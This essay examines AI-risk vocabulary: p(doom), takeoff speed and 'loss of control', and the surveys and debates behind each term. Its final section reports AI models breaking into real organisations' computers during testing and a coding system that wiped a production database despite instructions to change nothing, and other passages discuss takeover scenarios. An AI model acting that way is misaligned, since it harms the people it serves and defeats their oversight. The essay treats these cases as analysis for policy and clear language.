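Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 members of the public without legal training. The judges had worked in criminal law for an average of 19 years and the attorneys for 13. Each participant read stories in which one person harmed another, on purpose or by accident. Half read gruesome descriptions of the injuries and half read plain ones. The harm was the same in both versions, so any difference in ratings came from the wording.

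Gruesome wording made members of the public judge the acts morally worse, but it made no detectable difference to the judges' or attorneys' ratings. The interaction between wording and profession accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance in the moral ratings, a modest effect. Baez and colleagues report no effect of wording on how much punishment participants chose or how severe they thought the harm was.

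To Kahn's side, this looks like an improvement in reasoning, because the victim suffered the same harm in both stories and it was the lawyers who treated the acts as equal. Cohn might see the same result as a warning, because she worried about becoming someone who no longer responds to a vivid description of an injury. The experiment somewhat favours Kahn's reading, since nothing in the gruesome version should have changed the verdict. In nuclear or AI policy, however, a vivid description may include something the abstract one leaves out, and ignoring it would then be a mistake.

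The study is also a limited guide to expertise in general. People who were less sensitive to gruesome language may have been more likely to become or remain judges. The researchers tested harsh wording, not euphemism. Despite their legal experience, the judges rated the same injury as more severe when somebody had caused it on purpose, as the other participants did. Baez and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random numbers influenced the sentences legal experts chose, and judges treated equal gains and losses differently depending on how they were described.

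General thoughtfulness may not do much to protect people from euphemism either. Gorodnicheva and colleagues found no sign that participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more were less open to euphemism, but with 38 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Knowing about the particular act weakens a euphemism's softening effect, according to Walker's experiments. An AI researcher or a missile analyst knows far more than a lay reader, so a single word should soften their judgment less. Someone who uses "collateral damage" every day knows it means dead civilians. But Walker's participants received facts about the act they were judging, and an expert's knowledge may be about something else. Cohn's strategists knew the accuracy and yield of a warhead, which is not the same as knowing what it does to people. Researchers who study AI extinction have no past case to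 learn from, so they know mostly about AI systems and not about how people would die. It is reasonable to expect that this kind of knowledge would protect them less, though no experiment has tested it.

Experts also speak mostly to one another, so their choice of words has a social value that it lacks when a stranger makes a statement in a laboratory study. Walker found that American partisans thought a speaker was more trustworthy and open-minded when the speaker used their own side's wording than when the speaker described the same event neutrally. A proposal to "expand voting rights" sounded better to liberals than one to relax voter identification requirements and expand postal voting. Anyone who wants to belong to a group therefore has a reason to adopt its terms, regardless of how those terms affect people's feelings.

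The effect of wording need not be permanent. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on linguistic framing, conclude that it is powerful but that people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others. Larkin, who had grown used to the language of nuclear strategy, describes this happening among specialists, who could still get upset about civilian deaths, but only when somebody raised the subject. The "closest thing to a fistfight" she ever saw among nuclear policy professionals broke out over the morality of the civilian deaths that a "limited" nuclear exchange might still cause.

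## P(doom)

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another, "What's your p(doom)?" The *p* is standard notation for probability, and the answer is usually a percentage. This figure is a *subjective probability*, which Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains as a person's degree of belief given the available evidence. It can't be an observed frequency, because there are no data on how often civilisations survive the invention of superintelligence. Subjective probability theory requires only that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another.

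### Where the term came from

The term is usually attributed to Tim Tyler, a programmer who wrote "p(doom)" in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Tyler has said that he began using it at about that time. He was arguing about predictions of the end of the world in general, not estimating the danger of AI, and he wanted to know why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He suggested that they wanted attention and that fear was good marketing. A year later he wrote "DOOM" in mocking capitals when he advised readers not to trust estimates from an organisation that wanted their donations to save the world.

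The earliest known user of the term was a sceptic making fun of other people's forecasts, but he may not have coined the version people use now. The next known use was in late 2021, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in a published discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody has traced a connection between the two uses. Many people assumed that the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented the term. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* begins with its writer's surprise at hearing him complain about it.

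The term reached the general public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about the technology. By December, a *New York Times* headline had called it a "grim new A.I. metric". It returned to the news in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising.

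### What the number leaves open

"Doom" may mean that everyone dies, that most people die, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, defines it to include extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The definition excludes a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper suggests "P(gloom)" for disasters that kill millions without ending humanity. Someone who expected AI to kill all but a few thousand people could truthfully report a P(doom) of zero if "doom" meant only extinction.

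A p(doom) figure also depends on which causes it counts. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a p(doom) of 2.6 per cent, defined as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It adds about 8 per cent for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Someone who heard only the first figure would badly underestimate how worried the author is.

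A P(doom) figure is also unclear unless it specifies a time period. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Finally, the listener needs to know what the speaker is assuming. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two higher estimates from the same period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent without saying by when. One person could consistently hold Hubinger's, Irving's and Williams's views, so the figures don't show which of the three is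 most frightened.

Some people also adjust their figure because other experts disagree with them. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered it to between 10 and 20 per cent after considering other people's opinions. Anyone who averages experts' figures without asking whether they made this adjustment will count some opinions twice.

### One person, three answers

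An invented example shows how much these choices can change the number. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by 2050. If that happens, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it seizes control of the world from people, and if it does, a 50 per cent chance that nearly everyone dies. To keep the arithmetic simple, she ignores every other way AI could cause a catastrophe.

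| What Anna takes "doom" to mean | Calculation | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence takes over and nearly everyone dies | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 5% |
| A superintelligence takes over, whether or not people survive | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |
| Nearly everyone dies, assuming that somebody builds a superintelligence by 2050 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| A superintelligence takes over, assuming that somebody builds one by 2050 | 0.2 | 20% |

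Anna has not changed her mind between the rows, and 10 per cent is the right answer to two different questions.

People can also give the same p(doom) and disagree about the risk. Suppose Ben thinks superintelligence by 2050 is only 10 per cent likely, but that if built it would have a 50 per cent chance of taking over and would then certainly kill nearly everyone. He also gets 5 per cent for the top row. If both then learn that a company is certain to build superintelligence by 2050, Anna's probability that nearly everyone dies rises to 10 per cent and Ben's rises to 50. They would probably want very different things from the government, but if they had compared only their p(doom)s, they would have thought they agreed.

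### Christiano's separate probabilities

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published a list of separate probabilities because people had misinterpreted figures he quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 points for systems that people build and 7 for later systems that those AIs build. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent, with 11 points for takeover and 9 for other causes such as more destructive war or terrorism. His largest figure, 46 per cent, was for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without a takeover, and 15 for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

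Newspapers and websites mostly wanted one number. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes Paul Christiano as saying "10-20 percent" for a takeover in which many or most humans die, but the headline gives only the upper figure. In May 2023 the *Independent* reported a 50 percent chance that AI ends in "doom". Both figures have some basis in his views, but a reader who saw both headlines might reasonably have concluded that he had become much more pessimistic.

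Christiano warned readers not to take even the separate figures too seriously. He called them best guesses, said he might give 33, 50 or 66 per cent for the same thing on different days, and advised people to treat them as having half a significant figure. In the discussion that followed, he guessed takeover would be about 50 per cent likely if nobody made any effort to prevent it, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. The list is still informative, showing, for example, that he thought most people would survive in about half of the takeovers he was imagining.

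### What AI Impacts asked

Journalists most often cite figures from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked some of its 2,778 respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports.

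The median was also 5 per cent among respondents asked about the same outcome within the next hundred years, but 10 per cent among those asked about an outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The higher figure is odd, because a disaster caused by loss of control is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds together. People often give an event a higher probability when the description includes a way it could happen, which may explain the difference. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 19.4 per cent, so part of the doubling in the median probably comes from people's habit of answering in fives and tens.

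Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that respondents asked instead about the full automation of labour gave a median more than 69 years later. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so researchers who had thought this through would not have given such different answers. This instability is a reason for caution when using the same respondents' answers to support a p(doom).

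AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, though it had collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The general question again covered both extinction and severe, permanent disempowerment. The median answer doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thought its sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies.

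The question does not specify how many people die. A researcher who answered 10 per cent may have meant a 9 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. Portfolio warns its readers about this, but "a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes us out" is much easier to repeat. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates and seem to have picked up the figure, so their agreement with the researchers adds little support for it.

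### An alarming word in a joking tone

"Doom" is more alarming than "existential catastrophe", so it is not a euphemism. In Tyler's comments it was a dysphemism that made other people's warnings sound hysterical. If p(doom) makes a terrible subject easier to handle, the tone in which people use the term is a more likely cause than the word "doom".

People exchange p(doom)s at parties, and an Australian rock band called its record label p(doom) Records. Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, complained that people had come to use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Someone who casually gives a p(doom) of 30 per cent has said that everyone in the room may well die, but the casual tone lets the conversation move on. Cohn noticed something similar in the nickname "Kneecap", whose derisive tone let strategists keep using an idea they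 did not believe in.

This comparison with Cohn is an inference, and the experiments on euphemism do not test it, because they compared mild words with blunt ones, not jokes with serious statements. A 2007 study of humour by Robin Nabi and colleagues offers some indirect support. It found that people paid close attention to comedy routines about political issues but discounted them as jokes. However, the study was about audiences, and Cohn was mainly worried about the speakers.

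The joke can also make people more frank. A cheerful researcher may never mention over lunch that she thinks humanity will probably die out, but "What's your p(doom)?" gives her an easy way to say so. The charge is therefore weaker against p(doom) than against the strategists' nicknames, such as "kneecap", which gave nobody a reason to mention the dead. People may still learn from the question to be frank without being upset.

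The notation also leaves out whoever would be responsible. In plain words, a p(doom) of 10 per cent might be "I think there is one chance in ten that some company will build an AI system that kills everyone". The short version sounds more like a weather forecast. Yudkowsky's first objection to the term is similar. He wants estimates that depend on what people do, and he would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Some readers replied that his question was no clearer, since it leaves open whose policy he means and how low the remaining risk has to be. But answering it does at least require saying what somebody should do.

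### The case for dropping the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) makes the fullest case against the term. He wants to reduce the risk from AI and thinks the term gets in the way. His first objection is that it is ambiguous, so two people who mean different things by "doom" will argue about the wrong question. In an example from a reader of his post, Alice says her p(doom) is 90 per cent, meaning that people will probably lose control of their future. Bob thinks this is even more likely than Alice does, but he doesn't mind it much and takes "doom" to mean extinction, so he answers 5 per cent. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks people will stay in control.

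King also thinks that explicit probabilities put people off. Most people find it strange to attach a percentage to a unique event, and they already find the idea that AI might kill them strange. When they hear both at once, he argues, they reject both. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change without first making everyone accept a theory of probability. Finally, he complains that a high p(doom) has become a sign of belonging to the group that worries about AI, and that opponents can dismiss the whole group as "doomers" once one member argues badly.

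King advises describing the exact event to people who are comfortable with probability, and telling everyone else something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." One reader objected that such sentences invite the answer that every technology is risky and people are still alive, and that it is hard to reply without saying how large this risk is. King's case is also weakened by the fact that the belief itself marks the group far more clearly than the notation does. He describes his argument as speculation based largely on arguing with people on Twitter, and he has no evidence that audiences respond better to his wording. The strongest part of the post is his complaint about ambiguity, which does not depend on how audiences respond.

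### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

*It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* goes further than King and argues that percentages imply a precision that intuition lacks. It prefers phrases like those American courts use for standards of evidence, such as "more likely than not". The best-known objection to this kind of phrase comes from Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's national intelligence estimates in the 1950s.

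In 1951 Kent's office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". An official at the State Department asked what that meant, and Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. People who agree that AI poses a "serious risk" could differ just as much about how likely they think the harm is.

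When Kent published the story in 1964, he proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" would mean about 7 per cent, give or take 5. On that scale, an analyst who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would have to report that it would almost certainly not happen. That phrase is much more soothing than the number, and although it describes only how likely the event is, a reader may take it as a reason to stop thinking about the subject.

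Later research mostly supports Kent's preference for numbers. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent. Many readers put it well below that, even with the definitions in front of them, but came closer when the sentence itself included the numbers. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 890,000 forecasts of political events and found that rounding them to a few broad categories, as verbal scales do, made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Wording can also affect decisions. Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose success was "quite uncertain", though they attached similar probabilities to both phrases.

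Disagreements are also easier to see when people give numbers instead of words. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups might have called extinction "very unlikely", although the experts' figure was about eight times as high.

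But Kent's report named the event, the victim and the year, and only the probability was vague. A p(doom) is usually a number attached to an event that nobody has defined, so it can look more precise than "serious possibility" while giving readers less information. The tournament avoided this by setting a date and defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, has since asked about a similarly specific outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people), according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article.

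A definition of catastrophe can include numbers and still be unclear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level if nothing changed. These estimates have a deadline and a stated assumption, which p(doom) rarely has. But a single severe hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts expected mass death or only large financial losses.

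### Can anyone score a p(doom)?

Defenders of numbers often add that events can prove a numerical forecast wrong. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to the deadline, someone who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01, and someone who gave it no chance scores a perfect 0. If humanity dies out, the second forecaster has done worse, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that a forecaster who cares only about the rankings should therefore always say zero. Bets on extinction fail for the same reason, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

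People can still score predictions about earlier events, such as when AI systems will reach a certain ability, and give more weight to forecasters who do well. They can also check whether someone's numbers are consistent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12 per cent and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more. If extinction counts as doom, he must think that at least three-quarters of doomed futures end in extinction by 2050. Christiano's figures of 20 and 46 per cent imply that, in at most 43 per cent of the futures he thought humanity had ruined, most people die soon after powerful AI is built. Readers can tell from these numbers that the two men differ over what a ruined future would be like, which they could not tell if both had only spoken of "serious risk".

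*How to define p(doom) and why it matters* proposes another way to define the number. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that lands on doom with probability *p* and on a good future otherwise. Someone who believes the real probability of doom is *q* should accept if *p* is lower than *q* and refuse if it is higher, so their p(doom) is the value of *p* at which they switch. Their attitude to risk makes no difference, because the wheel and the real world have the same two possible outcomes.

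If people might also survive under an AI takeover, a person's answer to the genie depends on how much they value being free as well as on what they expect AI to do. Anna gives a 5 per cent chance that nearly everyone dies, a 5 per cent chance that people survive under an AI takeover, and a 90 per cent chance that neither happens. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to her, a future in which nearly everyone dies is worth 0, and survival under the AI is worth *m*, between 0 and 1. Leaving the world alone is then worth 0.90 + 0.05*m*, and spinning the wheel is worth 1 − *p*. The two are equally good when *p* = 0.10 − 0.05*m*, and the method takes this value of *p* as her p(doom). It is 5 per cent if she thinks life under the AI would be as good as freedom, and 10 per cent if she thinks it would be as bad as nearly everyone dying.

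## Takeoff

A p(doom) rarely indicates how quickly the disaster would unfold. People who discuss AI risk treat that as a separate question, called takeoff speed. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and its speed depends on how long it lasts, not on when it begins. Someone can think human-level AI is fifty years away and still expect it to become superintelligent within a week of arriving.

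### From "explosion" to "foom"

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass people and should be expected to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces a more specific mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good in 1959. In *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) imagined taking a machine as able as "the baby Newton", teaching it about its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

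Good's best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning. He called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence before that condition, which is in ordinary English and is the only part that mentions control.

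In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. They called such rapid self-improvement "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is apparently a sound effect. Readers of one post, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), wondered whether it was an acronym, a muffled explosion or the noise of expanding shaving foam.

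Yudkowsky expected foom to come largely from *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms and so gets better at rewriting them. He compared it to reinvesting the income from a bond. At 10 per cent a year, $100 grows to $600 in fifty years if the owner sets the interest aside, and to nearly $12,000 if she reinvests it. He thought that such a loop would either peter out or go foom, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that the rate of return could be anything. Compound growth of 10 per cent a year doubles a quantity in about seven years, while 10 per cent a day doubles it in about seven days. The objection is right about the equation, because recursive self-improvement is a mechanism that can run at any speed. But Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump, for example that a slowly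 improving AI might take over thousands of badly defended computers.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help itself build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that the team's self-improvement had not been recursive enough.

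### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines takeoff as the period that begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has access to modern information and tools, and ends when it vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of humanity. He distinguishes three speeds of takeoff by how much time they would leave for a response.

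| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions and systems, but not develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little except carry out plans made beforehand |

Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable. He expresses the speed as a fraction:

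rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. While people do most of the work, the effort grows only as fast as they can add to it. Past a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Growth then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low around human level, but he admits the equation is only qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms.

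In a review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the world economy, but not that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could overtake everyone else in weeks. He thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that no project could get better at all of them at once. He wrote that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging an "industry" and waving it about in the town square. The word "takeoff" hides this disagreement because it can refer to one machine or to the whole economy.

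### A slow takeoff that isn't slow

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a version that economists could measure. As AI Impacts quotes him, a slow takeoff means that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At a constant growth rate, doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Hanson put the current doubling time at fifteen years, or just under 5 per cent growth a year, so even the slower of Christiano's two rates is about four times the current one.

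Suppose world output is 100 in 2030, 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035. Christiano's definition makes this a slow takeoff, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. If AI went from human level to far beyond humanity in those five years, Bostrom would call the same takeoff moderate. An official who had read only Bostrom might hear "slow" and assume that she had decades.

People who worry about AI have themselves criticised the term "slow takeoff". Raymond Arnold, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), writes that he long assumed a slow takeoff would take more calendar time. Christiano mainly meant that progress would be smooth, and Arnold thinks smooth progress could well bring superintelligence sooner. He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", and predicts that "slow" and "fast" will mislead policymakers. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson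 On Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that a gradual takeoff can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

"Hard takeoff", a synonym for "fast takeoff", has no settled definition either. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, defines it as taking "minutes, days, or months", so a two-month transition is hard by the wiki's definition but moderate by the one in Bostrom's book. Each definition is usable, but a speaker who says "fast takeoff" without specifying one is not using a technical term in any useful sense.

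### Who is missing from the curve

In plain words, "a fast takeoff with misaligned systems" means that a company could build a machine about as capable as a person, and within days that machine or its successors could become far more capable than all of humanity combined. The machines would pursue aims that nobody at the company intended and might kill many people or everyone. People could do almost nothing about it beyond what they had arranged in advance.

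The short phrase omits the company, its decision to build the machine, and the people who might die. Because it doesn't imply that anyone dies, the rewriter has to ask the speaker whether they meant that, or write "might". It does convey the lack of time to react, which "AI could kill everyone" would leave out.

Bostrom illustrates takeoff with a graph of one system's capability over time. People appear on it as two horizontal lines, one for the abilities of a typical adult and one for those of humanity as a whole. He fixes both lines at their 2014 level, so they would not move even if the system killed everyone as its capability rose.

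Such curves resemble the warheads in Cohn's account, though nobody seems to have published the comparison. In Krauthammer's example the reference point was the number of surviving missiles, so a country could be counted as ahead while its people burned. Bostrom's curve also measures machines, but he drew it to work out how much warning people would have, and he does not treat a higher curve as a gain for anyone. The comparison fits better when a company presents rising capability as its achievement.

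Christiano's measure is closer to Krauthammer's. It would count a year in which world output doubled even if machines were building more machines and no people were left. Christiano used output to time events, not to judge them, and he considered the harm to people separately by giving probabilities for takeover and mass death. But output may also be a poor guide to timing. Yudkowsky has objected that he expects growth of about 5 per cent a year to continue until everybody suddenly falls over dead. If he is right, a government that watched economic growth for signs of a takeoff would see nothing unusual. Cohn had a similar objection to predicting wars from missile ratios.

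### Runways and explosions

"Takeoff" is an oddly cheerful name for a period that could end in everyone's death, and Cohn might have listed it with "Christmas tree farm." An aircraft takeoff is a planned event, with a chosen destination, a trained pilot and passengers who have bought tickets. The economist W. W. Rostow had already given the word a hopeful meaning in the 1950s, when he described the "take-off" of poor countries into sustained growth. It is unclear whether writers on AI borrowed the word from him or directly from aviation.

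The metaphor is apt in one respect. A pilot on the runway reaches a speed beyond which it is no longer safe to abandon the takeoff, and people who fear a fast takeoff worry about a similar point, though they rarely use this part of the metaphor. "Intelligence explosion" sounds more dangerous, although Good used it for something he thought humanity needed. "Foom" is comic, like "Kneecap", and may make the subject easier to joke about. The experiments on euphemism did not test any of these words.

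### A rule that works at only one speed

The strongest reason to keep the distinction is that it changes what a government should do. Suppose a law requires AI companies to report their systems' abilities every ninety days, so that a regulator can order a halt if the systems become dangerous. During a twenty-year takeoff, the regulator would receive about eighty reports and could correct the rules whenever they failed. A takeoff lasting three days would have a one in thirty chance of including a reporting date. Even then, officials would have at most three days to read the report, agree on what it meant and enforce an order.

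If a takeoff might be that fast, the useful rules are those already in force, such as a requirement to get approval before building a system that might reach human level. Bostrom thinks that if it takes decades, people will find better solutions along the way and most early preparations will become obsolete. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly says in its textbook that a slow takeoff would let people fix problems with their safety methods before AI became much more powerful.

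Having less time to make a decision can also change it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the history of the past century runs ten times faster, which would reduce the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed that the group would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if it had had to decide in twenty-four hours. Routine procedure is even slower. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator had to give fifteen days' public notice of advisory meetings on vaccines.

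This defence justifies talking about speed more than it justifies the word "takeoff". "Within three days" and "over twenty years" are ordinary English and would not have confused Arnold. Bostrom's term adds a start and a finish, so that two people who say "three days" are timing the same thing. Specialists who need that can keep the term and give the number with it.

### The words in 2025

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses "intelligence explosion" for something much slower than foom. It predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and it discusses longer, healthier lives as well as new weapons and an AI takeover. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) keeps the old meaning of "foom", in which a small team's system reaches superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes's jargon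 is the more flippant of the two, but he still mentions death, describing this system as having no intrinsic interest in "whether humans live or die".

Companies have also taken up the vocabulary. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" by announcing that "the takeoff has started". A *singularity*, in this sense, is a change so great that people cannot predict what lies beyond it. Altman then wrote that "humanity" was close to building superintelligence, but it was a few companies, including his own, that were trying to build it. He acknowledged the danger by writing that people must solve the problem of alignment, but he presented the takeoff as something to welcome.

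Altman also described scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but he specified that this was not the same as a system updating its own code with no human help. Yudkowsky had used "recursive self-improvement" for an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with. In Altman's looser sense, people may still direct every step, much as Engelbart's team did with its tools. A reader who knows only the older definition could think the phrase describes an emergency, while an investor might take it to mean that the company's research is going well.

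## Loss of control, and how real incidents are named

People who fear a takeoff often call its bad outcome *loss of control*, meaning that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that in other industries the phrase can refer to a skidding car, an aircraft that leaves its flight path or a missing radioactive source. In writing about AI, it can refer to a program that cheats on a test or to human extinction.

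Recent events have made "loss of control" easier to check than "p(doom)" or "takeoff". In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations. Companies, investigators and reporters then described the same acts in very different words.

### How much people have to lose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes these from the unwanted behaviour of present systems. The definition does not require deaths, though some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible. The previous edition required "no clear path to regaining control",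 which left it unclear whether a slow and ruinous recovery would count, but the new wording includes such cases.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly than the Safety Report does. Its definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That is arguably a loss of control under the code, but not under the Safety Report, because people easily regained control. A company could therefore report losses of control under the code and still truthfully say it had none by the Safety Report's definition. A bill that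 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader still, and includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divide loss of control into three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to stop. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The researchers read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 of these scenarios were concrete enough to compare. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and the rest included engineered pandemics, a large war and damage to essential infrastructure. Extinction may be overrepresented among the 12, because the researchers kept only scenarios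 whose cost they could estimate, and the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate.

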